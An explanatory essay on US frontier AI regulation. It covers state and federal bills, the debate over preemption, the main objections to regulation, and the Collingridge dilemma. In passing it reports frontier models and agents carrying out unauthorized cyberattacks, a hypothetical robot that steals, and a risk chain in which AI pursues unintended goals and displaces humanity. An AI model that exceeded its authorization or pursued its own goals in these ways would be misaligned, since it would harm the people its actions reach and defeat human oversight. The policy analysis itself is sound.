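# Alternatives to Frontier AI Regulation and the Limits of Regulating New Technology

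## What frontier AI regulation covers and where the dispute stands

Frontier AI regulation is law aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models and at the companies that train them, known as frontier developers. A general-purpose model is a single system that can write software, answer medical questions, draft contracts and operate other programs. The models that count as frontier change as the technology improves, and one at the frontier in 2024 would be ordinary today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples of frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts. Many opponents of these laws accept that frontier AI could do serious harm, and some have proposed other ways to prevent it, such as lawsuits, insurance and better defences for likely targets.

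Frontier AI regulation mostly addresses catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or very large property damage. Statutes define this with numerical thresholds, which in California's SB 53 are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. National Law Review lists the center's concerns as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and chemical weapons, areas where such an incident could originate. Other kinds of law cover harms such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation or a hiring program screening out older applicants.

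Lawmakers single out a few companies partly because the danger grows with capability, and only a few companies can pay to train the most capable models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models that solve complex, multistep problems on their own and that have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Lawmakers also focus on large companies because a company with billions in revenue can afford to meet requirements that would bankrupt a start-up. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the main federal bill by saying it covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Democratic committee leaders in the House asked just five frontier companies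 to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection.

### The ways law can act

A legislature can act before any harm has occurred or wait until afterwards. Rules that apply beforehand are called ex ante, and the strictest form is licensing, which bars a product's release until an official approves it. In the United States, for example, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The Trump administration, usually hostile to AI rules, considered something similar in May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how fast attackers could exploit software flaws. National Law Review reported at the time that certain frontier models would have needed government clearance before release, and that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had publicly compared the idea with FDA review.

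Mandatory testing is less restrictive than licensing, because the developer must have its model examined but nobody necessarily gains the power to refuse release. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits before release, alongside enforceable safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. If the law forbids the release of a model that fails its test, mandatory testing is in effect a form of licensing.

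Disclosure rules require developers only to provide information, and need not specify how safe a model must be. Their effect comes from what customers, journalists, courts and later legislatures do with that information. HB 286, a 2026 Utah bill, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

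Tort liability applies after harm has occurred, when people whom a company has wrongfully injured can sue it for damages. The CLAIM Act, a discussion draft by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create a federal right to sue a developer whose AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. The draft would leave state law in place, according to National Law Review. Liability lets a developer train and release what it likes, but supporters hope that the prospect of paying damages will make it careful.

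Finally, the law can punish the person who misuses a model rather than its developer. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. Prosecution suits that offence because a person chose to commit it. It works much less well when an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) attacks a computer network that nobody told it to attack. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed liability for technology firms in such cases at a hearing on 30 September (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

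### Rules on models, on companies and on uses

A legislature must also decide what triggers the duty, whichever instrument it picks. A rule on models ties the duty to the system itself, usually through a compute threshold, which is a set amount of computation used in training. Utah's HB 286 covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the federal FRONTIER Act uses the same figure. Computation is only a proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a model's abilities become apparent only in testing and sometimes only in use.

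Rules on companies apply based on characteristics of the firm, such as its revenue. HB 286 placed its heaviest duties on developers that earn at least $500 million a year, which spared university laboratories and small firms that happen to cross the computing threshold. Rules on uses apply based on what someone does with the system, regardless of the model's size or its maker's wealth. Colorado, for example, has placed duties on deployers, the businesses that put an AI system to work in high-risk settings. HB 286 also included a rule of this kind, which required a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.

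Much of the argument over who should regulate depends on these distinctions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel at which Doug Fiefia, the Republican state representative who wrote HB 286, said he would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give the federal government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* argues from a libertarian position that a law on model development passed in Sacramento or Albany may end up governing everyone, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. Cato has the same worry about some rules on uses, such as bans on AI discrimination, because compliance can change how a company designs its product. That is plausible, but these rules surely affect other states less,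 because a company can more easily change how it offers a hiring tool in Colorado than train a separate model for Colorado.

### The position in early December 2026

The United States still has no federal statute on frontier AI. The main steps so far are these:

- August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models begin under the European Union's AI Act; the European Commission's power to fine those providers follows in August 2026.
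- September 2025: California enacts SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: the White House publishes a legislative framework that asks Congress to override burdensome state laws.
- 23 July 2026: sponsors from both parties introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House, which has not passed it.
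- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, with effect from January 2027.

Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was meant to preempt state AI laws, that is, to displace them with federal law. A president cannot do that by signing an order, but he can instruct federal agencies. The order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and refer them to a new Justice Department task force whose sole job is to challenge such laws in court. States with onerous laws would also lose access to part of a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued throughout that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy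 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Agencies carried out the order slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but National Law Review reported in May that the Commerce Department's review of state laws and related work at two other agencies were still unfinished. One of those agencies, the Federal Trade Commission, voted on 1 July to seek comments on a statement that federal law already overrides a statute like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission lacks the power to preempt state law. By then, Colorado had replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original act, but no court had ruled before it was replaced. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, though the timing alone does not prove it. No judge has yet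 endorsed the administration's theory.

The framework of March 2026 came from the order's instruction that White House officials draft recommendations for Congress. It is four pages long and not binding. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from a Georgetown University research centre, describes it as a list of recommendations with no directives even for the executive branch. The framework's central request is that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The framework also favours existing agencies over a new AI regulator and opposes state laws that regulate how companies develop models. It does not settle the hardest questions of liability.

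### What the election changed

The election made that request much harder to grant. After a recount in Minnesota on 3 December, Democrats hold 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, with two House runoffs due in Louisiana on 12 December, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Democratic bills generally use floor preemption, in which a federal law displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. On 19 November Trahan, a co-author of the FRONTIER Act, outlined a rewrite of the bill along those lines. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, had not signed on to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described them. Companies that might have accepted federal duties in exchange for escaping fifty sets of state rules would now have to follow many of those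 state rules as well.

It is less clear whether the new majority can pass a strong law. The day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that Congress would pass a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over four Republicans, and Hawley's example suggests that some are willing. A veto is the larger obstacle, because overriding one takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Hashim's forecast therefore depends on Trump agreeing to sign, and Hashim admits that nothing about Trump is certain. In September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits, and he has encouraged the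 industry to police itself.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Their proposals range from NIST standards to a federal charter like a bank's, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with them, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus in Congress on the core of a bill, on preemption, or even on whether the Senate should have a new AI committee. At the panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, expected some federal action but doubted it would be broad. These forecasts seem better founded than Hashim's, at least for a bill that requires government approval of models. A narrower law on disclosure or incident reporting is more likely, and so is more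 legislation in the states, where Democrats will hold 30 governorships.

Both sides cite polls. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, and they see this as something close to a mandate. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which under 1% named AI and data centers as their most important issue. The two results are compatible, because a voter can care a good deal about AI but more about the cost of living. The polls suggest that voters will tolerate or even welcome a law, but they are little evidence of which law voters want.

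### Who is on which side

Parts of the AI industry support regulation, so the dispute does not divide neatly between industry and safety campaigners. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Four months earlier the trade group CCIA had asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad state AI law, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can want binding federal rules and no state rules. CCIA's Schruers says he wants a consistent national standard. In support, CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that depends on the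 group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

Republicans have split more openly. In February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill sponsored by Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then unseated a state senator in the June primary, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. In Washington, Hawley has pressed for a vote on an AI bill he wrote with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By May the administration was considering requiring government clearance for frontier models, a far heavier rule than the disclosure bill it had opposed in Utah.

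"Opponent of regulation" can thus mean several things. One opponent objects to state laws but would accept the same duties from Congress, another accepts disclosure but rejects licensing, and a third wants no ex ante rules. Few now argue that nothing needs to be done. Keith reports that the trade group's president, the privacy advocate and the Republican legislator at the December panel all agreed that AI requires greater oversight. A sceptic who agrees with them but still opposes the current bill has to explain what should be done instead.

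## Why some people oppose it, and what a workable alternative must answer

People's reasons for opposing frontier AI regulation determine which alternatives they can consistently support. Someone who thinks federal agencies are incompetent may still trust the courts, but someone who doubts that frontier AI is dangerous has little reason to make developers buy insurance against the danger. The six objections that recur in the debate start from different premises, and a few conflict with each other.

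### Risk estimates are too weak to justify rules

Campaigners for AI safety often cite a probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that legislators should not act on such numbers. They see only three ways to justify one. The first is to reason from similar past events, as an insurer does when it estimates one driver's risk from other drivers' accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to work from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, but no comparable model exists for AI.

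That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on the question in late 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with special training in forecasting, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

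Forecasters' track records cannot show whose risk estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet would score almost as well overall, because so few events are that rare. If the lowest figure a forecaster will report is ε, the number of forecasts needed to detect the difference grows as 1/ε⁴ under one common scoring rule (the logarithmic score) and as 1/ε⁶ under another (the Brier score). With a floor of 1%, that is roughly a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

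Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a moral premise, that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, officials must be able to explain the danger as well as cite a figure for it. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, and favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

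Narayanan and Kapoor develop this wider position in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" means comparable with earlier general-purpose technologies such as the internet, whose effects spread only as fast as firms could build products and change how they worked. On this view, businesses will not give an AI system important decisions until it has proved reliable at lesser ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them instead, they expect its maker would withdraw it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and they worry more about inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power than about extinction. They treat deliberate misuse separately because attackers do not have to wait for slow-moving organizations to adopt the technology. The outcome of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps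 attackers or defenders more.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. That seems right, since effects that start gradually can speed up later. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, points out that the argument also does not apply to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

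*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) gives the fullest reply to the argument about probabilities. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says that the moral premise would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments already act on risks that nobody can calculate precisely, such as pandemics. When a catastrophe is possible but its probability is unknown, he recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks forecasters have more to go on than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. They can separately estimate the chances that someone builds AI more capable than people, that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that it then displaces humanity as humans have displaced other species. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of the overall risk.

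Multiplying the three chances does not make the estimate more reliable. If each could reasonably lie anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product lies between 0.1% and 73%, which is no improvement on the tournament. Maximin is not decisive either, because a bad rule might make the worst outcome worse. But Tokson's point about precedent stands, and the frontier statutes do not depend on a risk of extinction. California's SB 53, for example, sets its threshold for property damage at $1 billion. For large cyberattacks, at least, forecasters can reason from past events, because computer worms have already caused billions of dollars in damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in a later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

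### Agencies lack the knowledge, staff and money

Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that society should build safeguards at the frontier first, but he doubts that a government agency can run them. His main example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on advanced AI chips. The controls date from October 2022 and have often had support from both parties in Congress. Yet the bureau lacked the money to enforce them properly, used outdated computer systems and, when Ball wrote, faced a possible budget cut. He reasons that if Congress underfunds a national security task that both parties favour, it could easily underfund an AI regulator too.

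Ball also expects regulators to need AI tools to supervise AI companies, but government agencies adopt new technology slowly. He thinks supervision will depend on developers sharing sensitive information, which they will hesitate to give to an office that could use it against them.

Ball is less pessimistic about staffing than many critics of government. Fixed pay scales and slow hiring are obstacles, but he concedes in a footnote that the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States had, by most accounts, recruited capable experts. Two institutes are a small sample, though they show that some specialists will accept lower pay for public service.

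Agencies are weak partly because of choices that Congress could reverse. *Radical Optionality* argues for building capacity in government in advance, because it assumes that a technology with such large effects on national security will inevitably need some official oversight. This is a fair answer to the claim that agencies cannot regulate AI, but a weaker one to Ball's prediction that Congress will not fund that capacity. The Commerce Department could not finish its review of state AI laws within the 90 days the president gave it.

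The alternatives need competent officials as well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets than restrict models, but they admit this requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the federal government has a poor record at all three. Ball's own proposal, in which private bodies certify developers, needs a public commission to license and audit those bodies. His evidence about the export-control bureau therefore best supports choosing mechanisms that need fewer expert officials.

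### A central regulator invites capture

Public choice economists assume that regulators, politicians and lobbyists pursue their own interests, and study what a rule is likely to achieve when they do. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the approach in 1962, and George Stigler applied it to regulation in 1971. The central problem is incentives. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to a few firms while costing each consumer a few dollars, so the firms lobby hard and the consumers barely notice.

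Regulators can be captured without bribery, because in complex technical fields like AI the regulated company usually knows much more than the regulator, and officials who deal with the same engineers every week tend to defer to them. Ball nevertheless thinks capture by AI firms is only part of the danger, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. He worries more about the industries and professions that AI threatens, including education, health care, finance, law and the media. A single regulator with power over frontier models would give all of them one place to lobby. As an example of what they might ask for, Ball cites a Nevada bill that would require a licensed professional to review AI output that competes with that profession's work. Such a rule could protect professionals' incomes even if it did not benefit their clients.

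Ball wants elected legislators to settle these conflicts openly, but lobbyists target legislators too. He concedes that the same pressures threaten regulation of almost any technology. He proposes ending the state's monopoly on regulation and letting several private bodies compete. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer several regulators to one. But if developers can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Ball's scheme includes penalties meant to prevent this.

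Ball has since faced the objection about capture himself. In May 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden, called for mandatory safety audits of frontier models in a New York Times article, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Ball-Buchanan-Bipartisan-AI-Security-May-2026* (2026). Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile newsletter piece, called such audits "a textbook regulatory moat" for companies that could already pass them. Audits do cost a small firm more relative to its revenue. But a law that applies only to developers earning $500 million a year, as the heaviest duties in Utah's bill did, can do little to keep start-ups out, at least until they grow.

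Courts are less exposed to this kind of influence. A lobbyist can cultivate a regulator for years but has no time to cultivate jurors picked at random for one trial. Ball correctly objects that random selection also lets people with no expertise write the first standards for AI.

### Regulation can raise the risk

Some people who take extinction seriously oppose regulation because they expect it to backfire. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn describes four ways this could happen in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, each in a short story about an imaginary federal agency or law:

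- A safety engineer suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to stop looking for them and work only on a minor fault in facial recognition, because outdated rules require a fix before release.
- Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot get permission to use large amounts of computing power. Defence contractors and big AI companies get it easily, because officials designed the process around them.
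- A frightening film prompts the United States to shut down its AI companies. Within four years other countries have caught up, including some with less interest in safety.
- A licence requirement for models above a compute threshold outlaws the useful open models. The few companies that hold licences double their profits and come to dominate the economy.

1a3orn offers the stories as illustrations of patterns and concedes that they cannot all happen. The stories come with two real parallels, the review boards that approve research on human subjects and American environmental law, which exempts some oil and gas projects from delays that similar renewable projects face.

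*AI as Normal Technology* gives a more concrete reason to worry about the last story. If only a few companies are allowed to offer powerful models, many products will depend on the same model, and a flaw in it will expose them all. Worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows and shared its flaws. Fear can also produce excessive proposals, and Lawfare cites the Trump administration's talk of licensing after Mythos as an example.

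Aircraft makers also deal with misdirected paperwork and rules that favour established firms, yet flying is probably safer than it would be without substantial regulation. A rule can waste much effort and still prevent more harm than it causes. 1a3orn has replied that people disagree far more about what makes AI safe than about what makes flying safe. Some expect language models to level off as harmless tools and others expect them to kill everyone, so a law might entrench the views of whichever side happened to win.

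That difference is real, but it counts mainly against laws that prescribe a particular safety method. 1a3orn's prediction concerns heavy regulation, and each of the four stories depends on an approval, a licence or a ban. It is much harder to see how a duty to report accidents could make them more likely, except by taking up the hours needed to write the reports.

### The law should punish harmful uses

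Many opponents would regulate what people do with AI and leave developers alone. The American Innovators Network, an advocacy group, draws this line between AI "outcomes" and AI "design" in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*. This position assumes that most serious misuse is already illegal, that a criminal deserves more blame than a toolmaker, and that most people who would lose access to a restricted tool have done nothing wrong.

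Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this objection in their 2026 essay. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts conduct before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency powers and executive orders. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. A ban on releasing certain models has at least the first two. By contrast, they consider voluntary testing before release mild and export controls on chips modest.

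They support the point with history. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that applies only to people who knowingly help a crime. The government also restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled those restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. In both cases the broad restriction would have affected many innocent users. Unlike an AI agent, however, neither technology could act without a person directing it.

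Ball agrees that prosecution should remain the main response to illegal uses of AI, but argues that it is not enough. In practice, laws that regulate how AI is used often demand paperwork from every business that deploys it, before any harm has occurred. He cites Colorado's original AI Act and the impact assessments in the European Union's AI Act. Such laws can burden far more companies than a rule for a handful of developers.

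His other reason is scale. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a single day, police would have to respond to each one at the taxpayer's expense, while the model's developer might owe nothing and so have little reason to prevent the next 10,000. This hypothetical case exposes a real weakness in use-based law, since one safeguard in the model could cost far less than thousands of investigations. A defender of such law could answer that banks might also block many of the payments, but they would then be arguing for protecting the targets and conceding that prosecution alone would fail.

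### A patchwork of state laws costs growth and helps China

President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and the US Chamber of Commerce have all supported a moratorium on state AI rules, according to S&P Global (2025). Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress, asks for temporary preemption and describes fragmented rules as a threat to national security. OpenAI asked for preemption in March 2025, arguing that state laws risked "bogging down innovation", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). These groups assume that state laws will conflict, that the conflicts will slow the spread of AI, and that the delay will reduce growth and help China catch up.

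CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) provides the best-known figure for that cost, a two-part estimate of $600 billion in federal savings through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper procurement. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that preemption would raise adoption among contractors by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain in productivity, and CCIA assumes that competition would force contractors to pass on the whole gain in lower prices.

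The remaining $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA takes a forecast from Penn Wharton that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, which is about $660 billion that year. It credits the entire gain to preemption and counts 17.3% of it as federal revenue. The calculation therefore implies that AI would add nothing to GDP by 2035 if states kept their power to regulate it, although CCIA itself claims only that "most" of the benefits would arrive later. If preemption instead raised AI's contribution to GDP by 20%, a figure CCIA uses for contractors but offers no evidence for, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion.

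Six months earlier CCIA had published a much lower total for the same policy, in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The change came from the inputs:

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 25% | 15% |
| Procurement savings | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Forecast behind the tax estimate | Goldman Sachs: growth 0.4 points higher each year | Penn Wharton: GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
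| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

CCIA calls the later estimate conservative because it uses Penn Wharton's forecast, the lowest of the four CCIA considered. But a cautious forecast of AI's economic benefit does little to make the estimate conservative if the analysis then attributes all of that benefit to one law.

Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber of Commerce, cites another estimate, a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. That law, which Colorado has since replaced, dealt largely with discrimination by automated systems, so the projection is of little use for estimating what rules for frontier developers would cost.

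Counts of state bills have the same limitation, because they cover every kind of AI law. CCIA found that legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. But in spring 2026 only California and New York had enforceable duties for frontier developers, according to Just Security. OpenAI has also become more relaxed about state frontier laws. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as sharing requirements that Congress should adopt nationally. For frontier developers, then, the patchwork of state laws is mostly a prediction, though not an absurd one given how many legislatures are now active.

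CCIA asserts that preemption would help the United States win the AI race against China but does not estimate by how much. A delay could matter if the American lead is only a few months, but nobody who makes the argument has shown that having to publish a safety plan would cause a delay that long.

Even a sound estimate of the cost of fifty sets of rules would only support replacing them with one set. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempts with a federal rule, and interprets Supreme Court precedent as forbidding Congress to bar state laws without also regulating the private conduct involved. The American Innovators Network insists that Congress has clear authority under its power over interstate commerce. Hung (2026) defends the states more strongly than Carnegie does, arguing that local experiments are valuable for governing a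 new technology. That argument is stronger for hiring software than for catastrophic risk, where a failed experiment in one state could injure people in every state.

### What each objection leaves open

The table shows which alternatives are consistent with each objection.

| Objection | Alternatives it leaves open | Alternatives it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates are too weak | Disclosure, research, protection of likely targets | Licensing, mandatory insurance |
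| Agencies lack capacity | Courts, insurers, private verifiers | Any scheme that needs a large expert agency |
| Regulators fall to capture | Courts, competing verifiers, laws that expire | A single regulator, standards that industry writes alone |
| Regulation raises the risk | Disclosure, protection of likely targets | Licences, compute limits, detailed technical rules |
| The law should punish uses | Prosecution, protection of likely targets | Developer liability for users' crimes, mandatory audits |
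| State laws form a patchwork | Any single national rule, voluntary standards | State statutes, and to some extent state courts |

Mandatory insurance is a poor fit for people who distrust risk estimates, partly because they think the danger is small, but also because an insurer has to put a price on it. If no forecaster can justify a probability, the premium is a guess that the law would force developers to pay for. Ordinary liability suits these sceptics much better. A developer that never injures anyone pays no damages, so someone confident that the harm will not happen should expect liability to cost little beyond legal fees.

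Opponents of a patchwork of state AI laws seldom acknowledge that relying on courts raises the same problem. Tort law is mostly state law and varies considerably by state, so leaving AI to the courts means leaving it to fifty systems of liability, unless Congress overrides those as well. Ball recognizes this and applies the argument about China to lawsuits, warning that one bad ruling could set American developers back by more than a month.

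People usually hold several of these objections at once, which can leave few options. Someone who distrusts agencies, opposes state law and would punish only the users of AI has ruled out most of what could change a developer's behaviour before an accident. They could still support protecting likely targets, but that depends on the agencies they distrust.

### Five questions for any alternative

Critics of regulation have shown ways it can fail, and their own proposals can fail in the same ways. Any alternative must answer five questions.

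1. Who sets the standard? It could be a legislature, an agency, a jury, an insurer, a private verifier or the developer itself. The choice usually trades expertise against independence, because the people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that make them.

2. Who can see whether a developer meets it? Most of the evidence sits inside the company. A customer sees only what the developer publishes, and a court sees internal documents only after someone has sued. Ball's belief that developers will be more open with a neutral private body than with an enforcement agency is plausible, but it depends on that body staying neutral.

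3. What does a violator lose? The penalty might be money, legal protection, insurance cover or permission to sell. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discuss a voluntary testing scheme, partly because the executive branch lacks clear authority to make testing compulsory. A developer that refuses a voluntary test loses some goodwill and perhaps nothing else.

4. Does it act before irreversible harm? The time available differs by threat. Lawfare suggests that a few weeks' warning might have been enough for the people defending computer networks against Mythos, whereas vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. Damages can compensate the victims of a later attack, but they cannot undo the release.

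5. How do people revise it? A technology is easiest to change while its effects are unknown, a problem called the Collingridge dilemma, so the first version of any rule will contain mistakes. Correcting a statute takes another vote, and courts correct doctrine one case at a time. A private body can rewrite its standards in weeks, which also makes it easier for a developer to press for weaker ones.

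## Why rules for a new technology are hard to time

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his best-known example, the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everyone knows the harms, but changing the car also means changing the roads, refineries and suburbs that depend on it, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment.

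### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions they could correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage before they undo it. People who cite his dilemma often conclude instead that governments should regulate early.

Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that a society should therefore keep several technical options open and prefer many small units to a few huge ones. If nobody knows what it would cost to fix a mistake, the option with low fixed costs is safer, because less money is lost in abandoning it. Collingridge's cautionary examples included prefabricated tower blocks and the US space shuttle, large projects that were hard to alter once under way.

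This flexibility costs money, since small units lose economies of scale. Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, for the same reason that nobody foresaw the pollution. Croy also thinks an urgent goal, such as a cure for AIDS, can justify a less flexible approach. He would make sure that some, but not necessarily all, of the options under development are easy to correct.

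Croy is right that the remedy needs some forecasting, but complete ignorance is rare. As he points out, people in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could predict the effects of cars. Similarly, nobody can list all the effects of frontier AI, but developers already know that they cannot undo a decision to release a model for download.

Laws can become entrenched as well, so an early rule may be hard to correct later. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes "ossification", in which federal rulemaking becomes so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid updating old rules and issue informal guidance instead. He also warns that early rules can lock in a technology's early designs.

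### How the dilemma has worked in practice

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found it real but less severe than its strongest versions imply. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. Chemists already understand what exhaust does, for example, even when it comes from a new kind of engine. Governments acted only after millions of polluting cars were on the road, but the controls eventually caught up.

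Regulators also did well with some risks from scientific research, because they could control a small community of researchers that depended on public money. In the 1970s biologists paused early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. No disaster followed, though Parson admits this could have been luck.

The hardest cases involved a kind of harm nobody had known about. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in wide use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. In such cases, honest scientific doubt mixes with lobbying by companies that sell the product. Parson also expects trouble when the harm depends on how people choose to use a technology, and when one name covers many different things, as he says "artificial intelligence" does.

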